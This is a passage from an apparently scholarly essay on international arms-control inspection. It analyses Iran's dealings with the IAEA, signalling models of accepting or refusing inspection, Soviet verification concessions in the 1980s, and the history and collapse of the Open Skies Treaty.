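Cooperation recovered a little and then collapsed. In 2025 Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo that dealt with practical worries about visiting bombed sites, such as contamination. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the strikes had not hit. But on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Nuclear sites also came under fire in the new war.

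In June 2026 Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The day before, Iran's foreign ministry had said it did not plan to let inspectors into the damaged sites. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The only inspection that autumn was at the undamaged Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel.

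The agency reported in November that, for lack of evidence, it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material out of weapons work, but it did not find that Iran had diverted any. At the board's meeting that month, the same four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

Iran's reasons for refusing inspections have shifted. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. Iran also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program, and asked for assurances that nobody would misuse what inspectors learned. A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi,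 said the inspectors probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections until it condemned the strikes.

The last demand looks like a bargaining position, because a condemnation would not protect anything. Grossi says Iran now makes the inspectors' return depend on a wider political settlement, but he wants gradual technical steps to go ahead in the meantime.

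### Inspecting a weaker state

The experience of Iraq and Iran does not support the claim in The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Tehran, that transparency is the surest protection against attack. Israel struck Iran days after inspectors had checked its uranium, and the United States invaded Iraq after inspectors had been back at work for months. Keeping inspectors out didn't help either. During Iraq's four years without them, American officials assumed the worst about what they couldn't verify, and Iran's missing uranium now invites similar assumptions.

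Bombing also changes what inspectors can reveal. In 2015 Iran could let them into its centrifuge plants at fairly low risk because its more sensitive secrets lay elsewhere. After June 2025, the most valuable secrets are whether the enriched uranium survived and where it is. An inspector can't confirm the first without learning the second, so the sealed cameras and limited routes that protect other secrets offer little protection here. The risk to Iran therefore depends on whether the agency can keep the location secret, and the agency has no way to prove that it can. Its position is somewhat like that of Iraq, which had to prove a negative.

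A discreet agency would ease the trade-off between transparency and security, but the United States and Israel had reasons to attack Iran that didn't depend on any leak, and a monitor can't promise restraint on their behalf. The obligations are also one-sided. When Iranians accused the agency of double standards, Grossi replied that Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is correct, but it means Iran gets no comparable inspections of Israel in return.

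Verification supported restraint in both countries for a time. It helped disarm Iraq, and it kept close track of Iran's uranium until the week of the attack. In neither case was this enough to prevent the stronger side from attacking, and the strikes on Iran hit the kind of civilian plant that the 2015 deal had treated as safe to open to inspectors. A new deal would have to make an inspected plant safer from attack than a hidden one, and only the governments that might bomb it can provide that assurance.

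## What accepting or refusing inspection reveals about intentions

Senior American officials took Saddam's refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons, but the weapons weren't there. Their inference had some basis, since a government with something to hide has a reason to keep inspectors out, but so does a government that fears spies. How much a party's answer to an inspection request reveals about its intentions depends on how often parties with other intentions would give the same answer.

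### Acceptance as a costly signal

Any government can easily say that it wants restraint, so one that plans to cheat will say so too. A costly signal reveals a party's intentions because a party with other intentions would lose too much by sending it.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilizing troops, or tie his hands by making a commitment that the public at home would punish him for abandoning. Accepting inspection can do both. Secrets that inspectors have seen are a sunk cost, because a state can't get them back. A treaty without a right to refuse inspectors ties a state's hands, because a later refusal is an open violation.

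The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied the idea of costly signals to reassurance, where a state wants to show that it is not a threat. Such signals work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Suppose a deal with inspections is worth 4 to a restraint-seeking state and 1 to an advantage-seeking one, before subtracting the harm from secrets that inspectors learn. If that harm is 2 for each state, only the restraint-seeking state accepts, so accepting reveals its intentions. If the harm is 0.5, both accept, and if it is 5, neither does. But if the advantage-seeking state dislikes the restraint itself and values the deal at −1, it refuses even when inspectors learn no secrets. Acceptance then remains a good signal of restraint-seeking however small the harm.

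### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, buyers will take silence as a sign of poor quality, so nearly all sellers will disclose. Economists call this "unraveling".

Suppose four firms sell products of quality 1, 2, 3 and 4, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every firm stays silent, buyers pay the average, 2.5. The best firm can get 4 by proving its quality, so it does. Buyers will then pay a silent firm only 2, so the firm with quality 3 discloses too. That lowers the price for a silent firm to 1.5, so the firm with quality 2 also discloses, and buyers know that the last silent firm has quality 1.

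The claim that refusing a safe check is a confession applies the same argument to governments and companies. According to lecture notes from Duke University (2025), the argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing and that the audience knows the sender has the information. Both assumptions often fail for inspections.

If proof costs 1.2 in the example, the best firm still discloses and keeps 2.8. The firm with quality 3 would keep only 1.8, less than the 2 it gets by staying silent, so it stays silent along with the two worst firms. For a state, the main drawback of proving compliance is the unrelated information it reveals. A state that complies fully but has many unrelated secrets can therefore refuse inspection, just as cheats do.

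The other assumption fails when a state may lack the evidence. A government that kept poor records of the weapons it destroyed can't prove that they are gone. If outsiders know that this happens, they can't tell from a state's silence whether it is cheating or has no proof to offer.

The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* explains that unraveling can also fail because the sender doesn't know what the audience wants to hear. Proof that pleases one audience may harm the sender with another, as Saddam may have feared with Washington and Tehran.

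Bargaining gives states another reason to resist inspection. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that officials who seem too eager for arms control may convince a rival that it can demand political concessions in return. A state might therefore refuse or delay inspections it finds acceptable in order to get better terms.

### Putting numbers on the answer

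Suppose that half of a government's possible rivals seek restraint and half seek advantage, and that 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second would accept inspection. Out of 200 rivals, 90 restraint-seeking and 30 advantage-seeking ones accept, so 75 percent of those that accept seek restraint. Of the 80 that refuse, only 10, or 12.5 percent, seek restraint.

Suppose a government thinks a rival is equally likely to seek restraint or advantage, and expects 30 percent of advantage-seeking rivals to accept inspection. If fear of spying cuts acceptance among restraint-seeking rivals to 50 percent, acceptance raises the estimated probability that the rival seeks restraint to 62.5 percent, and refusal lowers it only to about 42 percent. A government that treated refusal as near-proof of bad intentions would misjudge 5 of every 12 refusals.

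The last two rows of the table show what might happen if inspections became much safer than in the first case.

| Case | Restraint-seeking rivals that accept | Advantage-seeking rivals that accept | Estimate of restraint after acceptance | After refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Fear of spying | 50% | 30% | 62.5% | 42% |
| Safer inspection, advantage-seekers still object to restraint | 99% | 30% | 77% | 1% |
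| Safer inspection, advantage-seekers had mostly feared spies | 99% | 60% | 62% | 2% |

Reducing the risk of spying during inspections makes refusal stronger evidence that a rival seeks advantage, because it removes the innocent reason to refuse. The effect on acceptance depends on why advantage-seeking rivals had been refusing. If they objected to being held back, they will keep refusing, and acceptance becomes slightly stronger evidence that a rival seeks agreement. If they mainly feared spies, many will now accept, and acceptance becomes weaker evidence. Spying seems likely to be the main concern for a patient rival that intends to comply for some years and break out later.

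More inspections can make up for a weaker signal. In the bottom row, 159 of the 200 rivals admit inspectors, compared with 120 at the start, and the inspectors' findings are better evidence of a rival's present conduct than its willingness to let them in. They are weak evidence of what the rival will do in ten years, which a costly signal would have helped predict.

These figures also depend on what the observer believed beforehand. In the starting case, an official who thinks only one rival in ten seeks restraint would raise that estimate to 25 percent after an acceptance. An official who thinks cheats accept as often as honest states would not change the estimate.

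### How Western officials read Soviet acceptance

In January 1984, at the opening of a 35-nation conference in Stockholm on reducing the risk of war in Europe, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called Western demands for inspection "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections* reported that in August 1986 the Soviet ambassador, Oleg Grinevsky, announced that Moscow could accept one or two mandatory inspections a year. The next month Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, came to Stockholm and accepted aerial inspection too, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Under the final accord, a state that suspected a violation could send four inspectors for 48 hours, and the host could not refuse.

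Western officials welcomed this without concluding that Soviet aims had changed. President Reagan said that the accord would reduce the risk of war "if faithfully implemented" (Reagan Library, 1986). Robert Barry, who headed the American delegation, told Congress in October that inspection without a right of refusal was perhaps the most significant advance in the accord (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, 1986). But he also noted that the Soviet side would not even agree to name the divisions taking part in exercises, which Western countries had done routinely since 1975, and that it insisted that inspectors fly in the host's aircraft. Senator Alfonse D'Amato, who chaired the hearing, questioned Soviet sincerity altogether, because he didn't expect a government that abused its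 own citizens to respect its agreements.

Barry seems right to have looked at what the Soviet Union did when it had more to lose from openness. One or two short visits a year to watch troops on maneuvers would expose little, so accepting them was fairly weak evidence of Soviet intentions.

*Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) recounts that the Soviet General Staff, the defense ministry and the KGB all opposed the concession. According to Grinevsky and an American delegate, Akhromeyev repeatedly accused Grinevsky of "state treason" in Politburo meetings. Yet Akhromeyev delivered the concession in Stockholm, so foreigners saw the head of the armed forces endorsing it. If these accounts are accurate, Gorbachev's decision to make the concession despite this opposition was strong evidence that he was serious. But Western governments could hardly have known about the opposition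 at the time, so it could hardly have worked as a signal to them.

Wheeler and colleagues also dispute the idea that verification substitutes for trust, which the Obama administration used to defend the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They argue that Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections because he had come to believe that Reagan would not exploit them. On that view, accepting or refusing inspection reveals what a state thinks of the inspector as well as its own intentions. The evidence is stronger for 1987 than for 1986, when Gorbachev made the Stockholm concession after meeting Reagan only once. Wheeler and colleagues concede that he might have made it without that meeting.

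A competing explanation is that the Soviet economy was too weak to continue the arms race. Wheeler and colleagues accept that this helped Gorbachev win support at home, but point out that his rivals for the leadership in 1985 would probably have chosen confrontation under the same pressure. The difference matters to a foreign observer, since a state that accepts inspection because it can't afford to compete may want restraint only until it recovers.

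Opinion in Washington remained divided in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted inspections in the talks on intermediate-range missiles. In September the CIA (1987) said his summer initiatives were designed to advance the Soviet arms-control agenda and win international public support. Its deputy director, Robert Gates, was among those skeptical of the administration's approach to Moscow, according to a State Department volume of documents. Reagan was delighted by the prospect of a treaty, but Time reported that he still accused Moscow of spreading a failed system by force and challenged it to publish an accurate defense budget.

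Later accounts are warmer. Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, described the new Soviet position on verification as a symbol of growing trust, according to the National Security Archive (2019). CIA historians (1999) wrote that Gorbachev had made major arms-control concessions to convince the West of his sincerity. Such accounts call for caution because people who write after the event know how it ended. In his memoirs, for instance, Gorbachev calls his April 1987 meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz a milestone, but he told the Politburo that week that it had got them nowhere.

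The effect of inspection is also hard to separate from that of other concessions. Under the 1987 treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Giving up 1,000 more missiles than the other side is a greater sacrifice than admitting inspectors, and a more visible signal.

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013) argues in *In the Eye of the Beholder* that leaders' personal biases, and the interests and habits of intelligence agencies, influence which signals each finds credible. This could explain why officials with access to the same facts disagreed. Some members of the first Reagan administration went further and assumed that the Soviet Union cheated by nature. Wheeler and colleagues write that these officials treated even a record of compliance as an imitation of good behavior. In the table's terms, they believed that cheats and honest states behave alike,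 so no inspection could have reassured them.

### Demanding inspection in the hope of a refusal

If refusing inspection looks like guilt, a government that doesn't want a deal can demand inspections it expects its rival to reject, then blame the rival when there is no agreement. Eisenhower's 1955 offer to open American and Soviet skies to each other's aircraft raised suspicions of this tactic.

Refusing a very intrusive inspection demand reveals little about a rival's intentions. If only 10 percent of rivals seeking restraint and 2 percent of those seeking advantage would accept the demand, a refusal lowers a careful observer's estimate that the rival seeks restraint from 50 percent to 48 percent. Making such a demand to discredit a rival works on people who hear only that one side proposed inspections and the other refused.

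A party that demands strict inspection takes the risk that its rival may agree. The United States had asked for "anytime, anywhere" inspections in the missile talks that collapsed in 1983, and it made a similar demand in March 1987. Officials said privately that the plan would put 200 Soviet inspectors at six to 14 American facilities and give Americans equal rights in the Soviet Union. Either side could also inspect other sites where it suspected banned activity, and a refusal would break the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S* (1987) described the Soviets as "threatening to say yes". Gorbachev had told American visitors that they might find him more demanding than they were, and in April he offered Shultz a stricter regime than Washington was prepared to accept.

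In August the United States cut back its own proposal, dropping the inspectors stationed at missile plants and allowing far fewer surprise visits. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported the official explanation that Gorbachev had agreed in July to eliminate these missiles entirely instead of letting each side keep 100 warheads. With no legal missiles, the factories would close and any missile that turned up would be a violation.

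That explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A total ban also makes a few hidden missiles matter more, as Coe and Vaynman's comparison of limits of zero and one hundred implies. In November, the two sides agreed to inspections at some missile plants after all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987).

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger gave another reason, saying that Moscow must not use verification to acquire American technology unconnected with the treaty. According to Time, the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies had resisted the original proposal because they feared that the Soviets might accept it, and a Pentagon official said the thought of Soviet inspectors in an American missile factory "drove our people up the wall".

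Time also reported that some hard-liners had seen the demand as a way to make Moscow reject a treaty. It did not name them, so this is weaker evidence than Weinberger's public remarks. By 1987 the administration as a whole clearly wanted a treaty. Probably some supporters of the demand wanted the inspections, others wanted Moscow to refuse, and few had thought about Soviet inspectors in California. Shultz came close to admitting this in March, when he said that verification was easy to talk about but "when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter".

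The retreat also illustrates Fearon's concept of tied hands. Reagan had attacked earlier treaties for weak verification, so conservatives protested when he softened his own demands, and Senator Orrin Hatch, normally an ally, predicted an outcry. The Los Angeles Times commentary *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* argued that years of accusations against the Soviets had persuaded the public that on-site inspection was essential, so the treaty had to rely on it for political reasons. A government that demands inspections as a tactic may therefore have to accept some.

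Once Soviet leaders knew that Washington was nervous about inspectors, they could propose very strict rules at little risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact to ‘Tilt’ to Stiff Verification* reported that by November they were seeking some measures more intrusive than the United States and its allies would allow. Either a sincere government or a bluffing one could have made those proposals, but Moscow then admitted the inspectors, which is evidence against a bluff.

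The American position in those months is evidence against treating refusal as a confession. The United States turned down inspections that its rival was offering to accept, and its officials said they were protecting secrets at sites unrelated to the missiles. A Soviet analyst who read this as a plan to hide missiles would have made the same mistake that American analysts later made about Iraq. The final treaty gave neither side a right to inspect any site at any time. An American inspection official explained in a National Academies volume that he could inspect only the 133 activities listed in the treaty documents, and only for the missile systems that the treaty covered.

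## The Open Skies Treaty and who gained from the flights

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph all of their territory, so that neither could prepare a surprise attack unseen. The Soviet Union refused. It regarded such flights as espionage and believed that the United States had more to gain from them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021).

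Soviet leaders were probably right that the United States would have gained more from the flights. The Fulcrum, an American news site, points out that American aerial surveillance was well ahead in 1955. The Soviet Union was also much more secretive, so the same number of flights would have exposed more of it. The refusal was therefore weak evidence that Soviet leaders planned an attack.

President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, saying that Soviet willingness to accept it "would reveal their commitment to change". He was treating acceptance as a sacrifice that would show sincerity, but it was a smaller sacrifice than in 1955. Both countries now had reconnaissance satellites, so aircraft would add much less to what each already knew about the other.

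The test soon lost its purpose because the Soviet Union was breaking up. Amy Woolf of the Congressional Research Service told Congress in *The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty* (2019) that in 1991 negotiators replaced a planned pact between two alliances with a treaty among individual states. Members signed it in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members. The treaty set no limits on weapons. It was a confidence-building measure, which lowers the risk of misreading a rival without proving that the rival is keeping a limit, although members could also use the pictures to check other agreements.

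### How a flight worked

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) laid down the procedure in detail.

1. **Quotas.** Each member had to accept a set number of flights a year over its territory and could make no more flights than it accepted. Any two members had the right to fly over each other equally often. No state could take more than half of another's quota, so Spain, which accepted four flights, would never receive more than two from the same country. Members renegotiated the distribution every autumn.
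2. **Notice.** The visiting state announced its flight at least 72 hours before arriving and told all the other members at the same time.
3. **Inspection of the aircraft.** On arrival, the host checked that covers still blocked the sensors, which only someone outside the aircraft could remove. It could then examine the aircraft and its equipment. It could also insist on supplying its own aircraft for the flight.
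4. **Flight plan.** The visitors handed over their route, which could pass over any point in the country, including military bases. The aircraft could not circle a site or cross its own path. The host had four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, for instance because of the weather, but its changes could not put any place off limits. Takeoff came at least 24 hours after the visitors submitted the plan.
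5. **The flight.** The host put two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus another monitor at each station from which the crew controlled a sensor. The whole visit could last no longer than 96 hours.
6. **The pictures.** The crew could not transmit any images from the air. Both sides watched while the film went into sealed containers, and the host could send officials to watch the processing. The host had a right to a copy made directly from the original, and so did any other member that asked for one.

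### What the rules kept out of sight

The treaty allowed only four kinds of sensor. Photographic and video cameras could have a ground resolution no finer than 30 centimeters, so two objects had to be at least that far apart to show up separately. The limits were 50 centimeters for infrared scanners and three meters for radar. At 30 centimeters an analyst can pick out vehicles, runways and rail lines but, according to the Congressional Research Service, not sensitive details of electronic equipment.

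Vaynman's test of a monitoring tool is whether the observed state can confirm that the tool collects no more than agreed. Open Skies did well on this test. Sensors had to be commercially available to every member, and all members could take part in certifying them. Since resolution depends on altitude, the rules set a minimum height for each sensor, and the crew could photograph a calibration target near the airfield to confirm the resolution. The aircraft could carry no equipment for intercepting electronic signals. American technicians had hidden such equipment in the cameras that UN inspectors used in Iraq, but on an Open Skies flight the host country searched the aircraft and sent its own people along.

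The notice period also let the host protect secrets. At least 96 hours passed between the announcement of a flight and the first photograph, and the host knew the exact route for the last 24 of them. It could call off a sensitive exercise or move new equipment indoors. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 1993 that the flights would compromise little or no sensitive defense information.

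These precautions had two gaps. A host can hide a tank in four days, but not a port or a power station, so the notice period did not protect infrastructure. Although members promised to use the pictures only for the treaty's purposes, nobody could check what a government did with its copies. The main American complaint against Russia later involved both gaps.

### The disputes

Members argued about the rules from the beginning. Alexander Graef (2020), an arms-control researcher at the University of Hamburg, describes the disputes in *The End of the Open Skies Treaty and the Politics of Compliance*. Members settled many of them in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, a body in Vienna that decides by consensus. In April 2016 Russia lifted its altitude restrictions over Chechnya. That year the United States also opened all its island territories to Russian flights, as Moscow had repeatedly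 asked. Three larger disputes lasted longer.

In April 2014 a Polish flight flew an unusually long path over Kaliningrad, a small, heavily armed Russian region on the Baltic, and Russia complained that it had disrupted civilian air traffic. In June Russia limited flights over the region to 500 kilometers. The treaty allowed 5,500 kilometers for flights from the airfield near Moscow that served Kaliningrad, and the region met neither of the conditions for a separate limit. Russia replied that 500 kilometers let one flight cover 77 to 98 percent of the region. That may be true, but it gave Russia no right to impose the limit, as Graef says.

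The treaty required flights to stay at least 10 kilometers from the border of any non-member state. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognized two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent and therefore closed a 10-kilometer strip along their borders. No other member accepted this reasoning. Georgia stopped applying the treaty to Russia in 2012. In October 2017 Russia won a flight over Georgia in the annual negotiations, and Georgia responded by blocking the entire distribution of flights, so no member could make its regular flights in 2018. The strip itself mattered little, because a plane with a panoramic camera could photograph across it if it flew high enough in good weather.

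In September 2019 an American and Canadian team was due to fly over Tsentr, a major Russian military exercise, on a route Russia had approved. Russia then refused to allow the second segment, citing safety, and the two sides couldn't agree on another route. More than 120,000 troops took part in the exercise, according to the Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative think tank that wanted the United States to leave the treaty. If an exercise made the airspace hazardous, the host was supposed to coordinate or suspend the activity, or offer another time, altitude or route.

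This third case seems the most serious. The limits over Kaliningrad and near Georgia kept other members from taking a few pictures, but the refusal in 2019 prevented them from observing a large concentration of troops, which is what a nervous neighbor would want to see.

By late 2019, according to Woolf, the United States had taken countermeasures, shortening Russian flights over Hawaii and withdrawing access to two air force bases that Russian crews had used on their missions. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Russia stopped offering American crews overnight accommodation. These steps gave both sides new grievances without improving either side's view of the other.

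The two countries also quarreled over cameras. Russia began using digital cameras instead of film on its flights over Europe in 2014, and in February 2016 it asked the other members to certify them for an aircraft that could fly over the United States. The United States, whose own aircraft still used film, blocked approval of new Russian cameras in 2018 but relented late that year.

### Whether Russia gained more

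In February 2015 Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), told Congress that he was very concerned about how Russia was using the treaty but would explain only in a closed hearing. Admiral Cecil Haney, who commanded American nuclear forces, said that the flights' effect on his command's capabilities had not grown since 2002, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia's Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA "Concern"* (2015).

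A year later, Russia was asking to bring digital cameras to the United States, and both men were more alarmed. Stewart said the quantity of data and the processing afterward would give Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on infrastructure, bases and ports, Defense News reported in *Pentagon Official Decries Russian Flights Over US* (2016). Haney now called the treaty a critical component of Russian intelligence collection against the United States. The State Department continued to defend the treaty.

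General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, warned that digital cameras could take many more pictures and that Russia might keep the raw data and later sharpen it beyond the 30-centimeter limit. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the Navy's submarine missile programs, disagreed in his answer to the same question from Congress. He wrote that the images resembled commercial satellite images already for sale and added "only incremental value" to Russia's other intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists published the two answers side by side.

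Rand's point deserves more weight than Graef gives it. Graef finds the American alarm surprising because the resolution limit had not changed since 2002. But a host could check the lens, the film and the altitude to verify what a film camera recorded. The information an analyst can extract from digital data depends partly on software that the host never sees and that keeps improving. The new cameras therefore weakened the host's ability to verify what was collected, which had made the flights acceptable, even though they obeyed the same limit.

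The treaty offered a partial remedy, since the United States had a right to copies of every Russian picture of its territory. American analysts could sharpen the images and find out what Russia might learn. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Russia Uses Open Skies Treaty to Identify Bombing Targets, U.S. Tells NATO* (2020) reports that Alexandra Bell, a former State Department official who wanted to keep the treaty, told Newsweek that the flights gave the United States some insight into how Russia watched American infrastructure. This remedy depended on Russia handing over good copies, and in 2015 the State Department was complaining that it did not.

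Russia probably gained more than the United States from the pictures themselves. The Washington Free Beacon's *Dunford* reports that Senator Tom Cotton made this argument to General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, citing the larger American satellite fleet, and that Dunford called it "compelling". Russia's satellites were weaker, so its aircraft could add more.

The number of flights doesn't settle who gained more, because a country with excellent satellites can fly often and learn little. The Congressional Research Service cites the State Department as saying that the United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States. But Code and Dagger's *US Pushing New Boundaries in Open Skies Flights Over Russia* reports totals that the department gave the website in 2017, 104 American flights and 66 Russian ones, which is a ratio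 of about 1.6.

The United States also caused part of its own disadvantage. The two American aircraft were nearly 60 years old and often broke down, and in 2017 the United States completed only 64 percent of its scheduled flights over Russia. Every member could use digital cameras, so Washington could have narrowed the gap by buying some.

A comparison of the two largest powers leaves out the members that gained most.

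| Members | What they could see without the treaty | What the flights added |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nearly everything, from its own satellites | Few new pictures, but contact with Russian officers and more secure allies |
| Russia | A good deal, from weaker satellites | Some useful pictures, though officials disputed how useful |
| Most European members | Very little of their own | Pictures of Russian forces that they could collect, keep and show to others |

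The Senate had known this when it considered the treaty in 1992. Witnesses agreed that neither the United States nor Russia would learn much, since both had satellites. Ambassador John Hawes, the American negotiator, said that most other members would gain a great deal and that the United States would be "a major indirect beneficiary" of their greater security. Some senators worried about spying by countries without satellites, which would now have pictures of America and might pass them on.

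American satellites could not easily replace the flights for these allies, because the United States rarely shares its most secret images. All members could also trust Open Skies pictures, since they knew when, where and how the crew had taken each one. In 2014 Ukraine invited a flight along its border to watch Russian troops gathering on the other side. It invited another on 6 December 2018, after Russia attacked Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait. Ukrinform's *Ukraine to continue to participate in Treaty on Open Skies* reported that in 2020 Ukraine's foreign ministry called the flights an important source of information for resisting Russian aggression.

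### The withdrawals

On 21 May 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would give notice of withdrawal the next day and leave the treaty six months later. He cited the Russian restrictions and, more seriously, said that Moscow "appears to use" the images to support a new doctrine of striking critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precise conventional weapons (Defense One, 2020).

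Officials offered no public evidence for this. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, said he could not go into the details and called the alleged use "not a violation per se", according to the Arms Control Association. This is puzzling, because members had promised to use the images only for the treaty's purposes, which do not include choosing bombing targets. Perhaps the department read that promise loosely or doubted that it could prove the charge. NATO had already disputed the claim that Russia's use of the images endangered American security. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, accepted that Russia had caused difficulties but said they did not justify leaving.

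The treaty became far more lopsided against Russia when the American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. Russian aircraft could no longer photograph the United States, while America's allies could still photograph Russia. Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes Moscow's conditions for staying. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov asked the other members to promise in writing that they would not send pictures of Russia to the United States or close parts of their territory to Russian flights because American bases were there. President Vladimir Putin said in December that flights by NATO members would "make everything available" to the Americans.

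Lavrov's complaint closely resembled Pompeo's, since both feared what a rival would do with the pictures. Russia had less reason to worry, because American satellites already watched its territory, but it had a stronger case that the arrangement was unbalanced, since it was now giving access to an alliance whose leading member gave none back.

Russia's conduct suggests it didn't expect to get its way. On 22 December 2020, it demanded that members accept its proposal in legally binding form before 1 January, though they were due to discuss it on 25 January. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking. On 15 January, Russia announced that it would begin leaving the treaty. Its foreign ministry said the American exit had upset the balance of interests among members, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency.

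As a candidate, Joe Biden had condemned the American withdrawal, and Russian officials said they might reconsider their own withdrawal if he reversed it as president. But rejoining would normally have required the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and in the spring of 2021 the Air Force planned to retire its two Open Skies aircraft. On 27 May the Biden administration told Russia that it would not return, citing Russia's failure to comply with the treaty. Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June, and Russia left on 18 December 2021.

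The treaty still has 32 members, according to the *Open Skies Consultative Commission* page of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members don't fly over one another, so they have had to find other countries to fly over. Avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“* (2026) reported that the Bosnian defense ministry had announced a German flight for May. RTV Slon's *Ministarstvo odbrane BiH najavilo nadzorni let od 15. do 19. juna* (2026) reported that a flight by a Turkish aircraft was announced for June, with Romania to follow in September. These flights keep crews trained and officers in touch, but members learn nothing from them about Russia, the country whose forces most of them worry about.

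### Cause or justification

Graef concludes that American opponents of the treaty turned legitimate complaints about Russian compliance into a national security case for leaving. Much of the evidence supports him. The gains had been unequal since 1992, and this had not kept anyone from joining. The United States did not accuse Russia of a "material breach", the legal term for a violation serious enough to justify ending a treaty, as it had over intermediate-range missiles. According to the European Leadership Network (2020), Pompeo said that Washington might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. But the United States kept to its decision even though Russia had let a flight cover 505 kilometers over Kaliningrad in February 2020, exceeding its own limit, and had offered in 2018 to reopen the Georgian strip if Georgia admitted Russian flights.

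But the worry about Russian gains was more than a pretext. Stewart and Haney raised it under President Obama, years before the withdrawal and against the wishes of the State Department. Some officials clearly believed that the flights did harm, but no one can say how much without access to the secret assessments.

An example with invented numbers shows how unequal gains and politics could together have led the United States to leave the treaty. Suppose the flights over Russia are worth 1 to the United States and 3 to its allies, and the Russian flights over America cost the United States 2. A government that counts its allies' gains in full gets 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 from the treaty and stays. One that counts a tenth of them gets −0.7 and leaves, although Russia behaves the same in both cases. A government that counts a third of them breaks even. If Benedict was right and the Russian flights cost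 less, say 0.5, even a government that ignored its allies' gains would stay.

Pompeo said that without the value allies placed on the treaty, the United States "would likely have exited long ago". The unequal gains thus gave Washington a lasting reason to leave, which it set aside as long as it cared enough about what its allies gained. Russia's restrictions on flights made leaving easier to defend, and by 2021 they were reason enough for President Biden not to rejoin, though he had wanted the United States to stay.

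Inequality explains the Russian exit better. George Perkovich argues in *No Losers* that when an agreement becomes unbalanced, the disadvantaged party looks for ways to cheat or withdraw. Russia was already doing some cheating before 2020, while the balance still suited it, so its restrictions need another explanation, such as secrecy about Kaliningrad or the quarrel with Georgia. After November 2020, it had much less to gain by staying.

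The states that relied most on the flights were mainly European countries that wanted warning of an attack and had no satellites of their own. They wanted to keep the treaty and had done little to damage it, but they could not keep it useful, because only Russia could open Russian airspace, and Russia had wanted to fly over the United States in return.

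## Confidence-building measures compared with formal verification

Most confidence-building measures require much less than Open Skies, which let a rival's aircraft fly over military bases. A government may only have to announce an exercise or fill in a form once a year, so rivals too suspicious to admit inspectors can often agree on such measures.

### Rules for ships that follow each other

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, and captains sometimes tried to force the other ship off course. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. It banned simulated attacks and shining searchlights at the other side's bridges, and it required several days' notice of dangerous activities on the high seas, such as missile tests.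 Officers of the two navies met every year to review complaints.

The agreement revealed almost nothing, because the ships were already watching each other and each crew could see whether the other was complying. It did not limit the size of either navy or where its ships could go.

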